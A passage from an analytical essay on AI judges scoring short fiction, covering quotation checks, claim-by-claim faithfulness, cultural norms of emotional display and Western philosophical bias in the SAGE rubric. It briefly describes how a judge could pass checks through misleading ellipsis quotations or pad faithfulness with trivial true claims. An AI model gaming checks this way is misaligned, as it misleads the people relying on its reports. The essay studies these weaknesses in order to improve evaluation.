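It discards questions whose quotations fall in the last two groups. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers, has a stricter rule for ellipses, which the rice bowl quotation passes. The rule splits a quotation at its ellipses and ignores parts shorter than ten characters. At least two parts must remain, and they must occur in the source in the same order.

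These rules have a loophole that matters for fiction. If a story says, "The widow did not weep for her husband," a judge could quote it as "The widow did … weep for her husband" and pass, because both parts appear in the right order. Approximate matching has the same weakness. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for assessing how new a research paper's ideas are, measures the similarity of two passages as 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words or punctuation marks and T is the total number in both passages. Ignoring the full stop, the quotation without "not" scores 2 × 7 / 15, or 0.93. OpenNovelty's threshold for accepting a quotation is only 0.6, on a score that combines such measures. A person should therefore read the full sentence behind any quotation that isn't exact.

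If OpenNovelty's model judges that an earlier paper undermines a claim to novelty but the program can't find the supporting quotation, the system automatically withdraws that judgement. SAGE has no such rule, even in its evidence review.

The best time to match quotations against the text is before the judge gives a score. Tapwal and colleagues tested a procedure in which the judge first writes notes with quotations, can't change them afterwards, and scores the summaries from the notes alone. When the true labels appeared, judges using this procedure changed their verdict in only 5% to 22% of cases. They also declared more ties, which was reasonable because many of the summaries were nearly identical. The quotations in the notes can still be false, but a program could search the text for them and remove the false ones before they affect a score.

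### Checking claims one at a time

Three of the widow rationale's five claims contain no quotation. To check them, a second model or a person has to compare each claim with the story. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, uses a judge that splits an answer into individual claims and calculates:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The hallucination score is 1 minus this number. If only the story counts as evidence, the rice bowl is supported and a strict reader rejects the other four claims, so faithfulness is 1/5, or 0.2. A more generous reader who also accepts the claim about the husband's authority gets 0.4. HalluScan's judge may also use general knowledge, and if it accepts the chopsticks on those grounds too, faithfulness is 0.6.

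General knowledge is a poor standard for this check because it relies on the same memory that produced the inventions. How the judge divides the rationale into claims also matters. The sentence about chopsticks makes two claims, that the custom exists and that the story evokes it. Checking them separately shows that the first is true and the second has no support.

The ratio also gives every claim the same weight. A judge could add that the widow has a son, that he is alive, that the house has a shelf, that the husband is dead and that the family owns nets. These five true but trivial statements would raise faithfulness from 0.2 to 0.6 without removing any of the inventions. For a literary rationale, the list of failed claims is more useful than the ratio.

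### Searching for outside evidence

In search-augmented evaluation, the judge can look for sources before deciding whether a claim is true. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about sound recordings. The judge uses a description of the recording for questions about the recording itself, and for questions about general knowledge it can also search the web, assess what it finds and search again if necessary.

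The same division works for the widow's story. Combined with the earlier checks, it gives these results for the five claims:

| Claim | Quotation match | Comparison with the story | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice bowl | Passes under the rule for ellipses | Supported | Not needed |
| "A wife of the tide" | Fails | Unsupported | Not needed |
| Burning nets | No quotation | Unsupported | Finds nothing |
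| Chopsticks in rice | No quotation | Absent from the story | Confirms the custom |
| Husband's authority | No quotation | Open to dispute | Unlikely to settle it |

"Unresolved" is a better label than "fabricated" for the burning of nets, because scholars can search databases of publications but have no complete database of funeral customs. The judge should still remove the detail from the rationale, because the story doesn't mention it.

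A search can also return a source about the wrong place. Yu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, gave a judge an expert's commentary to consult while it scored other models' critiques of artworks from six cultures. The average score was 3.26 out of 5 with the right commentary and 3.48 with none, which suggests that the judge was more lenient without a reference. With a commentary from the wrong culture, the average fell to 2.14. Similarly, a judge that finds an article on Japanese funerals could mark down a story set in a Korean village for lacking Japanese rites.

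A person who knows the region could prevent this, but not simply by approving the judge's conclusions. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a project on labelling historical documents, cites research in which annotators who saw a model's suggestion tended to defer to it. The project's reviewers must instead choose between two conflicting answers. For the widow's story, a reviewer could see the sentence about the bowl with two readings, rejection and grief, without learning which one the judge preferred.

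After these checks, the judge still has to rescore the story, because its 4.0 for cultural specificity depended largely on rituals that the author never wrote about. With only the rice bowl left as firm evidence, the story might score 2.5 on SAGE's scale, but matching, splitting and searching can't determine that number.

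## Western norms of emotional expression, and the check for them

The judge that called the dry-eyed widow shallow applied a norm that grieving people cry. People in different societies learn different norms for showing emotion, which psychologists call *display rules*. Ekman (1993), who introduced the term with Wallace Friesen in 1969, defines them as culture-specific prescriptions about "who can show which emotions, to whom, and when". In Round 2 of SAGE's emotional layer (L5), the judge checks whether it applied Western display rules in its first assessment.

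### Display rules

In *Are facial expressions universal or culturally specific?*, Ekman recalls that even if his research in New Guinea supported Darwin's view that facial expressions are universal, he would have to explain why anthropologists such as Margaret Mead believed the opposite. His answer was that people share the same expressions but learn when to suppress, weaken, exaggerate or mask them.

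In an early test, 50 Japanese and American students watched distressing films. The two groups made similar faces, but when a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students smiled to hide their distress and the Americans did not.

This study is the oldest of 21 that Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) review in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*. Fourteen of the 21 found cultural differences. Spontaneous expressions were largely alike across cultures and differed mostly in strength and frequency. Athletes at the 2004 Olympics, for example, made similar faces at the moment of victory or defeat, but within seconds those from collectivist countries masked their feelings more than those from individualist ones. Expressions posed on request varied more.

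Some of the differences don't fit the usual picture of an expressive West and a reserved East. In another study of athletes, those from North America and Europe showed shame less strongly than those from countries such as China and Japan. One of the fourteen studies compared children in Paris with children on the French Riviera.

The acceptability of showing emotion also depends on the situation. In *When to Laugh, When to Cry* (2025), 1,120 people in the United States, Türkiye, China and the Netherlands judged how acceptable it is to laugh, cry or groan in front of others. The patterns were broadly similar in all four countries. An earlier American sample had judged such expression more acceptable in private and among close friends or family. The widow in the fishing village is at home with her son, so a rule about composure in public would not explain her calm.

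### Why "Western" is too broad

*Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?* (Yeung, Lun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. In its first study, 12,549 people in 48 countries and regions, most of them students, rated how often they felt each of 30 emotions and how often they expressed it. Yeung and colleagues subtracted the feeling rating from the expression rating and standardised the difference. A score below zero means people show an emotion less often than they feel it.

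| Country or region | Negative emotions | Positive emotions |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | −1.16 | −0.54 |
| Norway | −0.97 | −0.22 |
| France | −0.83 | −0.44 |
| China | −0.77 | −0.67 |
| Japan | −0.57 | −0.43 |
| United States | −0.55 | −0.07 |
| Hong Kong | −0.51 | 0.04 |
| Italy | −0.16 | 0.21 |
| Ghana | −0.13 | 0.12 |

The Swiss held back negative emotions more than anyone else in the study. Japan and the United States, the two countries in the early experiment, were almost the same on negative emotions and differed only on positive ones. China and Hong Kong differed widely on positive emotions, as did France and Italy on negative ones.

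Social trust, the quality of government and human development each accounted for about a quarter of the variation between countries in how far people held back negative emotions. A country's individualism did not predict this. A second study, with 19,690 people in 65 countries and regions, confirmed the pattern somewhat more weakly. Yeung and colleagues suggest that people have less need to signal distress where institutions deal with their problems.

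In an earlier study, Matsumoto and colleagues (2008) did link individualism to expressiveness. But they asked people what someone *should* do with a feeling, while Yeung and colleagues asked people what they actually did. Westerners may therefore have an ideal of openness that many of them don't live up to. A judge's expectations are closer to what Matsumoto and colleagues measured, because the judge is assessing how characters should behave.

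These studies deal with faces, voices and questionnaires. Fiction also follows literary conventions, so an author from an expressive society can still write restrained prose.

### How a norm enters the score

Two of SAGE's four emotional criteria, psychological interiority and emotional granularity, favour stories that reveal characters' thoughts and distinguish their feelings precisely. A story that conveys grief through gesture and silence might score 4.0 on each of the other two, complexity and coherence, but 2.0 on each of these. If all four count equally, its average is 3.0, or moderate on SAGE's scale.

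Wang and Zhou try to prevent some of this by defining affective complexity in a way that doesn't require characters to express their feelings openly. They cite Hemingway's remark that an iceberg moves with dignity because only an eighth of it is above water. They also rate Katherine Mansfield's "Miss Brill" high on granularity because the narration conveys exactly the feeling that the character misnames.

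Western fiction also uses restraint, as Hemingway's story of the couple at the station shows, and a judge can undervalue it in an American story as well as a Chinese one. However, Wang and Zhou illustrate the emotional criteria with eight works, all Western, and give no example of a gesture whose emotional meaning depends on a non-Western custom.

Display rules can also affect the score for emotional-narrative coherence. Wang and Zhou require feelings to be in proportion to the story's stakes. A judge that expects a new widow to weep may treat her calm as out of proportion to her loss and mark the story down for incoherence.

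The same criterion can also penalize open emotion. Wang and Zhou treat sentimentality and melodrama as signs of low coherence, but some display rules require people to exaggerate their feelings. If a story is set where mourners customarily wail at funerals, a judge that rewards understatement like Hemingway's may call an ordinary funeral melodramatic. That would also be projection, although here the Western norm favours restraint.

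### Three questions about one scene

In Round 2, the judge has to answer three questions about its first assessment:

1. Did it penalise restrained expression as shallow?
2. Did it apply Western norms of emotional display?
3. Did it reward explicit language without checking the substance?

Suppose that the scene after the burial reads as follows:

> She washed his rice bowl and set it upside down on the shelf. "Are the nets dry?" she asked. Her son said they were. She took the bowl down and washed it again.

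In Round 1, the judge writes that the widow shows no grief and that her question about the nets is implausible so soon after a burial. The first question in the check should prompt the judge to reconsider the bowl, which was already clean when she washed it again. The contrast between her practical words and this needless washing justifies a higher score for affective complexity and a slightly higher one for granularity. Neither score should be very high, because the scene is short and the gesture could express grief, guilt or dread.

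The second question is about the judge's remark on the nets. That remark depended on the assumption that a mourner would put work aside, but a family that lives by fishing still needs dry nets. Without that assumption, the mourner's behaviour follows from her situation, and the coherence score can rise.

The third question changes nothing here because the passage has no explicit emotional language. It would matter if the author had added, "She felt a deep, unbearable sorrow and an endless grief." That sentence has several emotional words but conveys little more than that she is very sad. A judge that raised the granularity score because of it should undo the increase.

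| Criterion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective complexity | 2.0 | 3.0 | Her practical words contrast with the second washing |
| Psychological interiority | 1.5 | 1.5 | The passage still gives no access to her thoughts |
| Emotional granularity | 2.0 | 2.5 | The gesture is specific but ambiguous |
| Emotional-narrative coherence | 2.5 | 4.0 | The burial and the family's work explain her behaviour |
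| Average | 2.0 | 2.75 | |

*Illustrative scores.*

The second question is the hardest to answer. In text-only mode, the judge may have to guess the culture from a rice bowl and some nets. Even if it guesses correctly, "Western" is still a vague term, as the differences between Switzerland and Italy show. The judge in this example avoids the difficulty because it only has to notice its own assumption about work and mourning, which doesn't require a theory of how East Asians grieve.

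### Can models read the emotion in the first place?

Removing a penalty for restraint helps only if the judge can then recognise what the character feels. An experiment with faces shows how recognition can fail across cultures. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) trained statistical models to predict people's feelings from their facial movements. A model trained on Japanese participants predicted Japanese feelings with a correlation of 0.80, while one trained on Americans predicted the same feelings with a correlation of 0.01. The Japanese faces contained plenty of information that the model trained on Americans couldn't use.

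Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, ran a similar test on written accounts. They used a survey from the 1990s in which students described times they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. They took 50 accounts per emotion from each of 15 countries, 5,250 in total, all in English or in English translation. The countries were Australia, Austria, Brazil, Bulgaria, China, Finland, Honduras, India, Malawi, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain, Sweden, the United States and Zambia.

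Six models from 2024 read each account 15 times, each time playing a person from a different one of these countries. The models had to choose which of the seven emotions that person would mainly feel in the situation. An answer counted as correct if it matched the emotion the student had reported, so random guessing would be right about 14% of the time. The test produced 472,500 answers.

| Model | Accuracy by writer's country | Accuracy by assigned role |
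|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% (China) to 80% (Austria, Malawi) | 72% to 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% (China) to 81% (Malawi) | 73% to 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% (China) to 80% (Austria) | 68% to 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% (China) to 75% (Austria) | 66% to 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55% (China) to 78% (Malawi) | 69% to 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% (China) to 75% (Malawi) | 62% to 64% |

*Averages from Turdubaeva and Lee.*

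The writer's country made a difference of 17 to 29 percentage points, while the model's role made a difference of only 1 to 7. Accounts from China were the hardest for every model, but the results don't divide neatly into East and West. GPT-4o judged 78% of the Indian accounts correctly and only 69% of the Swedish ones.

Giving a model a role that matched the writer's country helped only sometimes. In the role of a Chinese person, GPT-4o judged 67% of the Chinese accounts correctly, five points above its average for those accounts. In the same role, Qwen and Mistral did slightly worse than their averages. Turdubaeva and Lee also told DeepSeek which country the writer came from, but this changed its average accuracy by no more than one point for any country.

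The models answered "sadness" too often. GPT-4o recognised 89% of the sad accounts, but only 56% of its "sadness" answers were correct. It recognised half of the angry accounts. One Chinese student was angry at being insulted in front of their parents, who believed the insults. GPT-4o answered "sadness" in three of the five roles that Turdubaeva and Lee list for this account and "shame" in the other two. A judge with the same bias could overlook a widow's anger even after it stopped expecting her to cry.

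The comparison between writers and readers is uneven because the writers were real people and the readers were roles given to a model in a prompt. The roles may have had little effect simply because naming a nationality barely changes a model's answers. No human readers classified the accounts, so the test can't measure how much a real reader's culture matters.

The scoring is also questionable because the models had to say what they would feel in their assigned role, but Turdubaeva and Lee compared this with what the writer had felt. Someone from the Netherlands might feel guilty where a Chinese student felt ashamed, and that answer would count as an error. Some accounts don't reveal the reported emotion. One student wrote about kicking a chair "to express my anger" but had listed the event under guilt. Short or poorly translated accounts could explain part of the low accuracy for China.

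Even so, DeepSeek's result is discouraging for a check that relies on a reminder about culture. SAGE's judge at least has a written rationale to reconsider, whereas DeepSeek had to answer in one word.

Film plots are closer to short stories than these accounts are. *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (Liu, Samir and colleagues, 2025) studied 80 plots from Wikipedia, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States. GPT-4o and people from each country wrote down the social norms in each plot, such as that having an affair while married is immoral. Other people from the same country then rated these statements.

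GPT-4o's norms were more generic than the human ones but about as accurate, except for a small but significant gap on the Chinese films. Asking the model to answer as someone from the country made no significant difference. The study measured social norms, not emotions, but a judge of fiction could have the same weakness. For example, it could write "She misses her husband" about the widow, which is true but would also fit almost any other widow.

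### Over-correction

A judge that has learned to respect restraint may start to find it everywhere. Suppose that the scene after the burial had been written like this:

> She washed the dishes. "Are the nets dry?" she asked. Her son said they were. They ate and went to bed.

The judge gives affective complexity a 2.0 in Round 1. In Round 2, it decides that it has penalised restraint, praises the "quiet East Asian dignity" of the scene and raises the score to 4.0. But nothing in the passage suggests that the widow is holding back any feeling, so the emotional depth the judge credits comes from its own idea of East Asia.

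SAGE's questions do little to prevent this. With a quiet text, the first two give the judge reasons to raise the score, and the third doesn't apply because the text has no explicit emotional language. None of them prompts the judge to check whether it has credited the text with feelings that the text doesn't convey.

The second question could even encourage a stereotype, because the judge may replace a Western norm with a cliché about another culture. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o mostly avoided stereotypes when it wrote norms for the films, but stereotypes reappeared when they asked it to predict whether people from a country would agree with a norm. A judge makes a similar prediction when it answers a question about how East Asians express grief.

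Wang and Zhou do not measure how often Round 2 leads to over-correction. Researchers could test for it with matched passages that differ only in setting. The judge could also answer a fourth question: which words in the scene convey the feeling, and would they still convey it if the village were in Norway? The second washing of the bowl would still convey it, but the dinner would not, so the judge should leave the dinner's score at 2.0. Norway is a fair comparison because people there reported holding back negative emotions more than people in China or Japan did.

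This question would be too strict for gestures with a local meaning. If people in the village turn a bowl upside down only for the dead, the gesture may lose much of its force in Norway. In that case the judge should name the custom and give its source, so that someone can check whether it exists.

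## Western philosophical frameworks, and the check for them

A judge that expects a widow to weep may also expect a serious story to face death as a European existentialist would, through a solitary character who finds that life has no given meaning and must decide how to live. The check on the existential layer (L6) addresses this expectation. In Round 2, Wang and Zhou have the judge ask four questions about its first assessment:

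1. Did it read existentialism into a text from another philosophical tradition?
2. Did it mistake explicit philosophical discussion for depth?
3. Did it assume that dark or tragic themes are more profound than joy, connection or ordinary life?
4. Did it miss depth because the text expresses it in non-Western vocabulary?

The first question names three philosophers. Martin Heidegger argued that people live authentically only if they face their own death. Jean-Paul Sartre held that people have no fixed nature and make themselves through their choices. Albert Camus called life absurd because people demand a meaning that the world does not supply.

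### Existentialist readings of Kawabata

In Yasunari Kawabata's novel *Snow Country*, Shimamura, an idle man from Tokyo, visits a hot-spring village once a year and has an affair with Komako, a local woman. Both know it won't last. An AI judge could easily associate the novel with Camus because of its empty hero, doomed affair and frozen landscape.

Some human critics have read Kawabata this way. Carriere, in *Writing as Tea Ceremony*, cites one who suggested that Kawabata may have connected Buddhist emptiness with Western nihilism, the view that nothing has meaning or value. Kawabata rejected the comparison in his 1968 Nobel lecture, describing the emptiness of Zen Buddhism as "a universe of the spirit in which everything communicates freely with everything". Carriere therefore reads the bare winter setting as evoking what is absent from it, such as summer, grass and friends. A judge that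 took the snow as a sign of meaninglessness would reverse its meaning.

An author's statement doesn't settle what a novel means, and a foreign comparison can still be useful. *The Breeze in the Ink Painting*, an essay in Ploughshares, compares Shimamura with the "superfluous man" of nineteenth-century Russian fiction: he pretends to find his uselessness amusing, but his emotional emptiness secretly frightens him. The comparison helps explain Shimamura without treating Kawabata as a Russian thinker.

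It can also be hard to say which tradition a modern text belongs to. Starrs points out that Kawabata's juxtapositions were a favourite technique of traditional Japanese writers that Western modernists had "rediscovered". The philosopher Keiji Nishitani studied under Heidegger in the late 1930s and later combined existentialism with Buddhist thought. For writers of this period, the judge would do better to check which passages an existentialist reading explains and which it gets wrong.

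### Plain language and cheerful themes

Kawabata began his lecture with a poem by the thirteenth-century Zen priest Dōgen. It names cherry blossoms for spring, the cuckoo for summer, the moon for autumn and snow for winter. A judge that looks for statements about time or mortality would find none. Kawabata explained that in the Japanese tradition, the snow, the moon and the blossoms also stand for the rest of nature and for human feelings. He praised the later poet Ryōkan, for whom profundity was not "in the abstruse".

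The second question should stop a judge from marking down such a poem for having no argument. But the judge still has to show how the images or their order convey an idea, because not every list of seasons is profound. This is difficult in text-only mode, because Kawabata's explanation depends on a tradition that the poem doesn't describe.

One of Wang and Zhou's own ratings conflicts with this question. They rate *Middlemarch* low on life philosophy because its heroine, Dorothea Brooke, acts from "intuition rather than systematic philosophy". But their definition of the criterion favours ideas that characters live out over statements inserted into the narrative. A judge that followed the definition and the second question would probably rate the novel higher than they did.

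Another poem from the lecture is a good test for the third question. *Tea and Aesthetics*, an article about the lecture, includes an English version of a verse by the priest Myōe, which consists of the word "bright" twelve times, a few uses of "and", and finally "moon". The article also explains the tea ceremony's idea of *ichigo ichie*, that each gathering happens only once, so the hosts prepare it elaborately to heighten the pleasure. A judge that assumes depth must be gloomy would credit a character who despairs at the thought that nothing lasts, but not one whom the same thought leads to choose the right flower for the tearoom.

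The same assumption can also disadvantage Western comedies, and the rubric encourages it. Wang and Zhou define "human condition" mainly through mortality, suffering, finitude and vulnerability. They cite Hannah Arendt's idea of natality, the human capacity to begin something new, but leave beginnings out of the list of experiences the judge should look for. All nine works that illustrate L6 rate high on this criterion, and none is mainly joyful. They include a novel about a murderer, a story about a man who starves himself for an audience, and a novel about clones whose organs others will take.

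### The ideas behind the terms

The fourth question gives examples of non-Western vocabulary: *anicca*, *dukkha* and *anatta* from Buddhism; *li*, *ren* and *he* from Confucianism; and *wu-wei* from Daoism. The published prompt doesn't define them.

The Buddhist terms mean impermanence, suffering and non-self. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha*, suffering includes the frustration, alienation and despair caused by experiencing that everything passes. One argument for non-self is that a self would have to be permanent, but nothing in a person's body or mind is. Later Buddhists compared a person to a chariot, because "chariot" is only a convenient name for parts arranged in the right way. People suffer when they take the name "person" too seriously and cling to "I" and "mine", and the suffering ends when they stop. The Buddha wants people to give up the sense of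 being an owner, which is almost the opposite of Sartre's advice to own their choices.

In Confucian thought, *li* is ritual propriety, which covers funerals and sacrifices as well as everyday manners. *Ren* is humaneness, the care for others that gives these practices their purpose. *He* is harmony among people who remain different. A conversation in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, shows how *li* and *ren* are connected. A student argues that one year of mourning for a parent is enough, instead of the customary three. Confucius asks whether he would feel at ease eating good rice and wearing brocade so soon. The student says yes. Confucius tells him to go ahead, but after the student leaves, calls him lacking in *ren*. The long mourning expresses a feeling that Confucius expects a good son to have.

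Daoists traditionally trace their philosophy to the mythical Laozi, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Daoism* gives more credit to Zhuangzi, who lived in the fourth century BCE. The New World Encyclopedia's *Wu-wei* translates the term as "non-action" or "actionless action", meaning living spontaneously in accordance with the natural flow of the cosmos. "Non-forcing" is a useful translation because *wu-wei* doesn't mean idleness. In the *Zhuangzi*, a cook carves oxen by guiding his knife through the gaps between the joints, and after nineteen years the blade is still sharp. Wang and Zhou's phrase "Daoist acceptance" leaves out this kind of skill.

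A scene of mourning in the same book shows what the fourth question is for. After Zhuangzi's wife dies, a friend finds him drumming on a tub and singing. Zhuangzi says that he grieved at first, but then saw that her life had come and gone as the seasons do, as part of the natural order. A judge that knew only Western vocabulary might call him callous, or mistake his song for defiance of an absurd universe.

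### How such a story can lose points

Suppose the story of the fishing village continues years later. On each anniversary of his father's death, the son fills the old bowl with rice, and he and his mother sit with it before they eat. He never asks why they do this. One year she is too ill to get up, so he carries the bowl to her bedside, and they wait there until the rice is cold.

This story depends on *li* and *ren*. In Round 1, the judge writes that the son "follows custom without examining it" and gives life philosophy and meaning exploration 2.0 each. In Round 2, it reports that it treated a lack of discussion as a lack of thought. The story implies a consistent view of how to live, in which people owe careful attention to the dead and the living. The son also changes the ritual so that his mother can still take part. The judge could reasonably raise the life philosophy score to 3.5.

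The meaning exploration score is harder to raise. Wang and Zhou reserve high scores for stories about how people build or question meaning. The son inherits a framework of meaning and maintains it, so a judge that applies the definition faithfully has to keep the score near 2.0.

Hemingway's "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place" gets high ratings on both criteria. An old waiter wants to keep the café open at night for people who need somewhere clean and bright to sit. Like the son, he finds value in an orderly routine. But Wang and Zhou give him credit for constructing meaning against *nada*, the nothingness he sees everywhere. The son feels no such nothingness, so his routine gets less credit.

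Buddhist stories can have a similar problem. Wang and Zhou base meaning exploration partly on Paul Ricoeur's idea of narrative identity, that people understand who they are by telling their lives as connected stories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for a Buddhist, realising that everyone is impermanent can undermine the belief that events matter because they belong to an open-ended narrative. Wang and Zhou do allow a high score for a story that takes meaning apart, provided that this is its subject. A story about a monk who argues that the self is an illusion could therefore score well, but one about an old woman who has quietly stopped telling herself the story of her life might not.

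### A Western yardstick

These examples lead to the main objection to the L6 check. The check has the judge reconsider its reading of the story, but the judge then rescores the story with criteria that come largely from Heidegger, Sartre, Camus, Emmanuel Levinas and Ricoeur. The judge may therefore correct its reading and still apply Western standards to the story.

A defender of SAGE could reply that the May paper's definitions also name Asian thought. They do, but only for two of the four criteria:

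| Criterion | Western thinkers named in May | Asian thought named in May |
|---|---|---|
| Life philosophy | Heidegger, Sartre, Camus | Confucianism, Daoism, Buddhism |
| Moral reflection | Levinas, MacIntyre | Confucian ethics of reciprocity |
| Human condition | Arendt, Nussbaum | None |
| Meaning exploration | Ricoeur, Gadamer | None |

The reply works best for moral reflection, which rewards conflicting duties and unresolved dilemmas. In the *Analects*, for example, a local ruler praises a man who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep. Confucius answers that in his village, fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers. A story about this conflict between honesty and family loyalty could score highly without any reference to Levinas.

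The reply is weaker for life philosophy. Wang and Zhou name three Asian traditions there but no Asian thinker, and their bibliography has no work of Asian philosophy. The definition also begins with authenticity and freedom, which are central to existentialism. All nine works that illustrate L6 are by European, British or American writers. The reply does not cover meaning exploration, where the son's story lost most.

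In the September paper, Wang and Zhou name only Western philosophers in their account of the L6 criteria. Buddhist, Confucian and Daoist thought appears only in the Round 2 check. They may have kept the account short to save space, since both papers report the same 600 evaluations. But if the judge's definitions were equally short, the prompt would introduce Asian thought only after the judge had given its first scores.

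To fix this, Wang and Zhou could change what earns a high score, since naming more philosophers would not be enough. For example, meaning exploration could include how people preserve meaning and pass it on. This would give a fair chance to both the son's story and a Western story about a family that keeps a religious custom.

Even the word "philosophy" can be a problem. In *The Kyoto School and the West*, Kasulis recounts how nineteenth-century Japanese thinkers believed that Western philosophy had no parallel in their own tradition and coined a new word for it, *tetsugaku*. When he wrote, the word still sounded Western, and most Japanese universities taught only Western philosophy under that name. A Japanese reader might therefore find great depth in a tea gathering without thinking of it as philosophical. Yet many philosophers consider the Buddha a philosopher, so the word's history doesn't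 show that his ideas are outside philosophy.

### Traditions missing from the list

The L6 check names only Asian traditions. The first question refers generally to "a different philosophical tradition", so a judge could apply it to an African or Arabic story. But the prompt gives no vocabulary from these traditions to help the judge notice what it has missed.

In Camara Laye's novel *The Radiance of the King*, white residents of an African country reject Clarence, a European man, over his gambling debts, as *Analysis of Camara Laye's The Radiance of the King* (2024) explains. He becomes immersed in African life and loses both his rationalist view of the world and his identity as a rational being. His apparent decline ends in salvation. A judge that knew only existentialism might read the novel only as a story of decline. Given the list from Round 2, it might call his loss of identity *anatta*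 and impose a Buddhist reading on an African novel.

Several critics have nonetheless defended a universal reading. The reference article *Laye, Camara* quotes Larson, who sees Clarence as an everyman struggling to adjust to life itself, and King, who sees him as proof that "the essential human experiences go beyond colour". On this view, the novel can belong to the existentialist tradition because it deals with homelessness, helplessness and the need to come together. Laye also acknowledged Kafka's influence, so the European comparison isn't just imposed from outside.

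Larson and King are right that people everywhere feel lost, and a judge should be free to compare Clarence with Kafka's characters. The comparison becomes a projection when it leads the judge to overlook what is different about the novel. Clarence is saved, and anyone who treats his homelessness as the whole truth about human life has to explain away his salvation.

The same issue arises with Islamic thought. In Naguib Mahfouz's short story "Zaabalawi", a man with an incurable illness searches Cairo for a holy man. He finally gets drunk in a bar, falls asleep and dreams of a beautiful garden. When he wakes, he learns that Zaabalawi sat beside him while he slept and has since left. A judge could read this as an absurd quest for someone who never appears when he is needed. A reader familiar with Sufism, the mystical tradition of Islam, might notice that the man came closest to Zaabalawi when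 he lost control of himself.

Wang and Zhou could add terms such as *ubuntu*, the southern African idea that a person becomes a person through other people, or *whakapapa*, the Māori idea of a genealogy that connects people with their ancestors and the land. But no list could cover every tradition, and a longer list would give the judge more labels to misapply.

### Finding Buddhism on cue

Human readers also tend to find the philosophy they expect. The web article *Snow Country* (2011) says that American and European writers had fallen in love with haiku and Zen aesthetics before Kawabata's novel appeared in English, and that the novel gave them these "Japanese" sensibilities "by the bucket load". Their enthusiasm may have been justified, but an AI judge that has just read a list of Buddhist terms has a similar reason to find Buddhism in the next Japanese story.

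The terms fit almost any story, because most stories contain something that ends, someone who suffers and someone who behaves politely. Hemingway's couple at the Spanish station may also be near the end of their affair, but a judge is unlikely to call that *anicca*. A judge that uses the word for Shimamura and Komako only because they are Japanese has invented the link to Buddhism, much as the judge in the earlier example invented a link between the widow's bowl and Japanese funeral rites.

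A judge can find better evidence in the novel itself. Carriere connects the affair with Tanabata, a festival about two stars, one of them a weaving maiden, that the Milky Way separates for all but one day a year. Shimamura visits once a year, the region he travels to is famous for its weaving maidens, and the last chapter refers to the Milky Way repeatedly. These details support a link with a myth that came to Japan from China, but they don't by themselves make the novel Buddhist.

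The traditions are also less uniform than a list of terms suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laozi* (2001) describes Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism as "multifaceted traditions with fuzzy boundaries". The list in Round 2 includes three Buddhist terms but not emptiness, the idea Kawabata himself discussed. A judge that searched only for the listed terms could miss it.

Carriere observes that calling *Snow Country* an example of *wabi* or *sabi*, two Japanese ideals of simplicity, doesn't explain what these qualities achieve in the novel. So even when such a term is correct, a judge that uses it to justify a higher score should quote the relevant passage and explain what the idea contributes.

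The judge should also check the author's attitude to the idea. In Lu Xun's "A Madman's Diary" (1918), the narrator opens a history book and finds Confucian words for virtue, including *ren*, on every page. Then he reads between the lines and sees only the words "eat people". A judge that recognised *ren* and praised the story for its Confucian humaneness would have identified the right tradition but missed that Lu Xun was attacking it.

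## What SAGE's results show about its bias check

Wang and Zhou's judge carried out Round 2 in all 600 evaluations. Neither of their papers reports how often the check changed a score or whether the changes were improvements, so readers have to infer its effect from other results. These are the main ones:

| Result | What Wang and Zhou compared | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Each score in Round 4 and Round 5 | 98.8% changed by less than 0.3 |
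| Agreement | The judge's final scores and the validator's | Over 94% differed by less than 0.5 |
| Group averages | Canonical, pulp and model-written stories | 4.02, 3.85 and 2.83 |
| Second model | GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet on 30 stories | Correlation of 0.775 |
| Two modes | Average scores with and without the text | 3.74 and 3.72 |
| Critics' rankings | SAGE's order and the critics' order for pairs of stories | 13 of 15 pairs matched |

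### Convergence

The judge is not allowed to change its scores in Round 4, so it enters Round 5 with the scores from Round 3. It gets no new passages or second opinion, and its own arguments for those scores are still in the conversation. This procedure almost ensures that the scores will change little. If the 98.8% covers all 2,400 scores (four criteria in each of 600 evaluations), only about 29 changed by 0.3 or more.

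The figure would be just as high if Round 2 did nothing, or if it did harm. Here are three possible histories of one score, for affective complexity in the scene where the widow washes her husband's bowl twice:

| Effect of Round 2 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the bias | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Corrects it | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
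| Over-corrects | 2.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

*Illustrative scores.*

All three converge perfectly.

Wang and Zhou also chart the average scores over the five rounds and describe them as stable by Rounds 3 to 4, which suggests that the scores changed somewhat earlier, possibly in Round 2. But the chart has only one line for each group of stories, and the canonical group combines Russian, Japanese and American fiction. If Round 2 raised a Japanese story's score by half a point and lowered an American one's by the same amount, the average would not change.

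Wang and Zhou don't report how many scores the judge revised in Round 2, in which direction, or for stories from which cultures, which would be more informative. On L6, for instance, a check against imposing Western frameworks should change the scores of Chinese and Japanese stories more often than those of French ones. Even these counts wouldn't show that the revisions were right. For that, Wang and Zhou would at least need to score the same stories without Round 2 and compare both sets of scores with an outside standard, and they don't report such a comparison.

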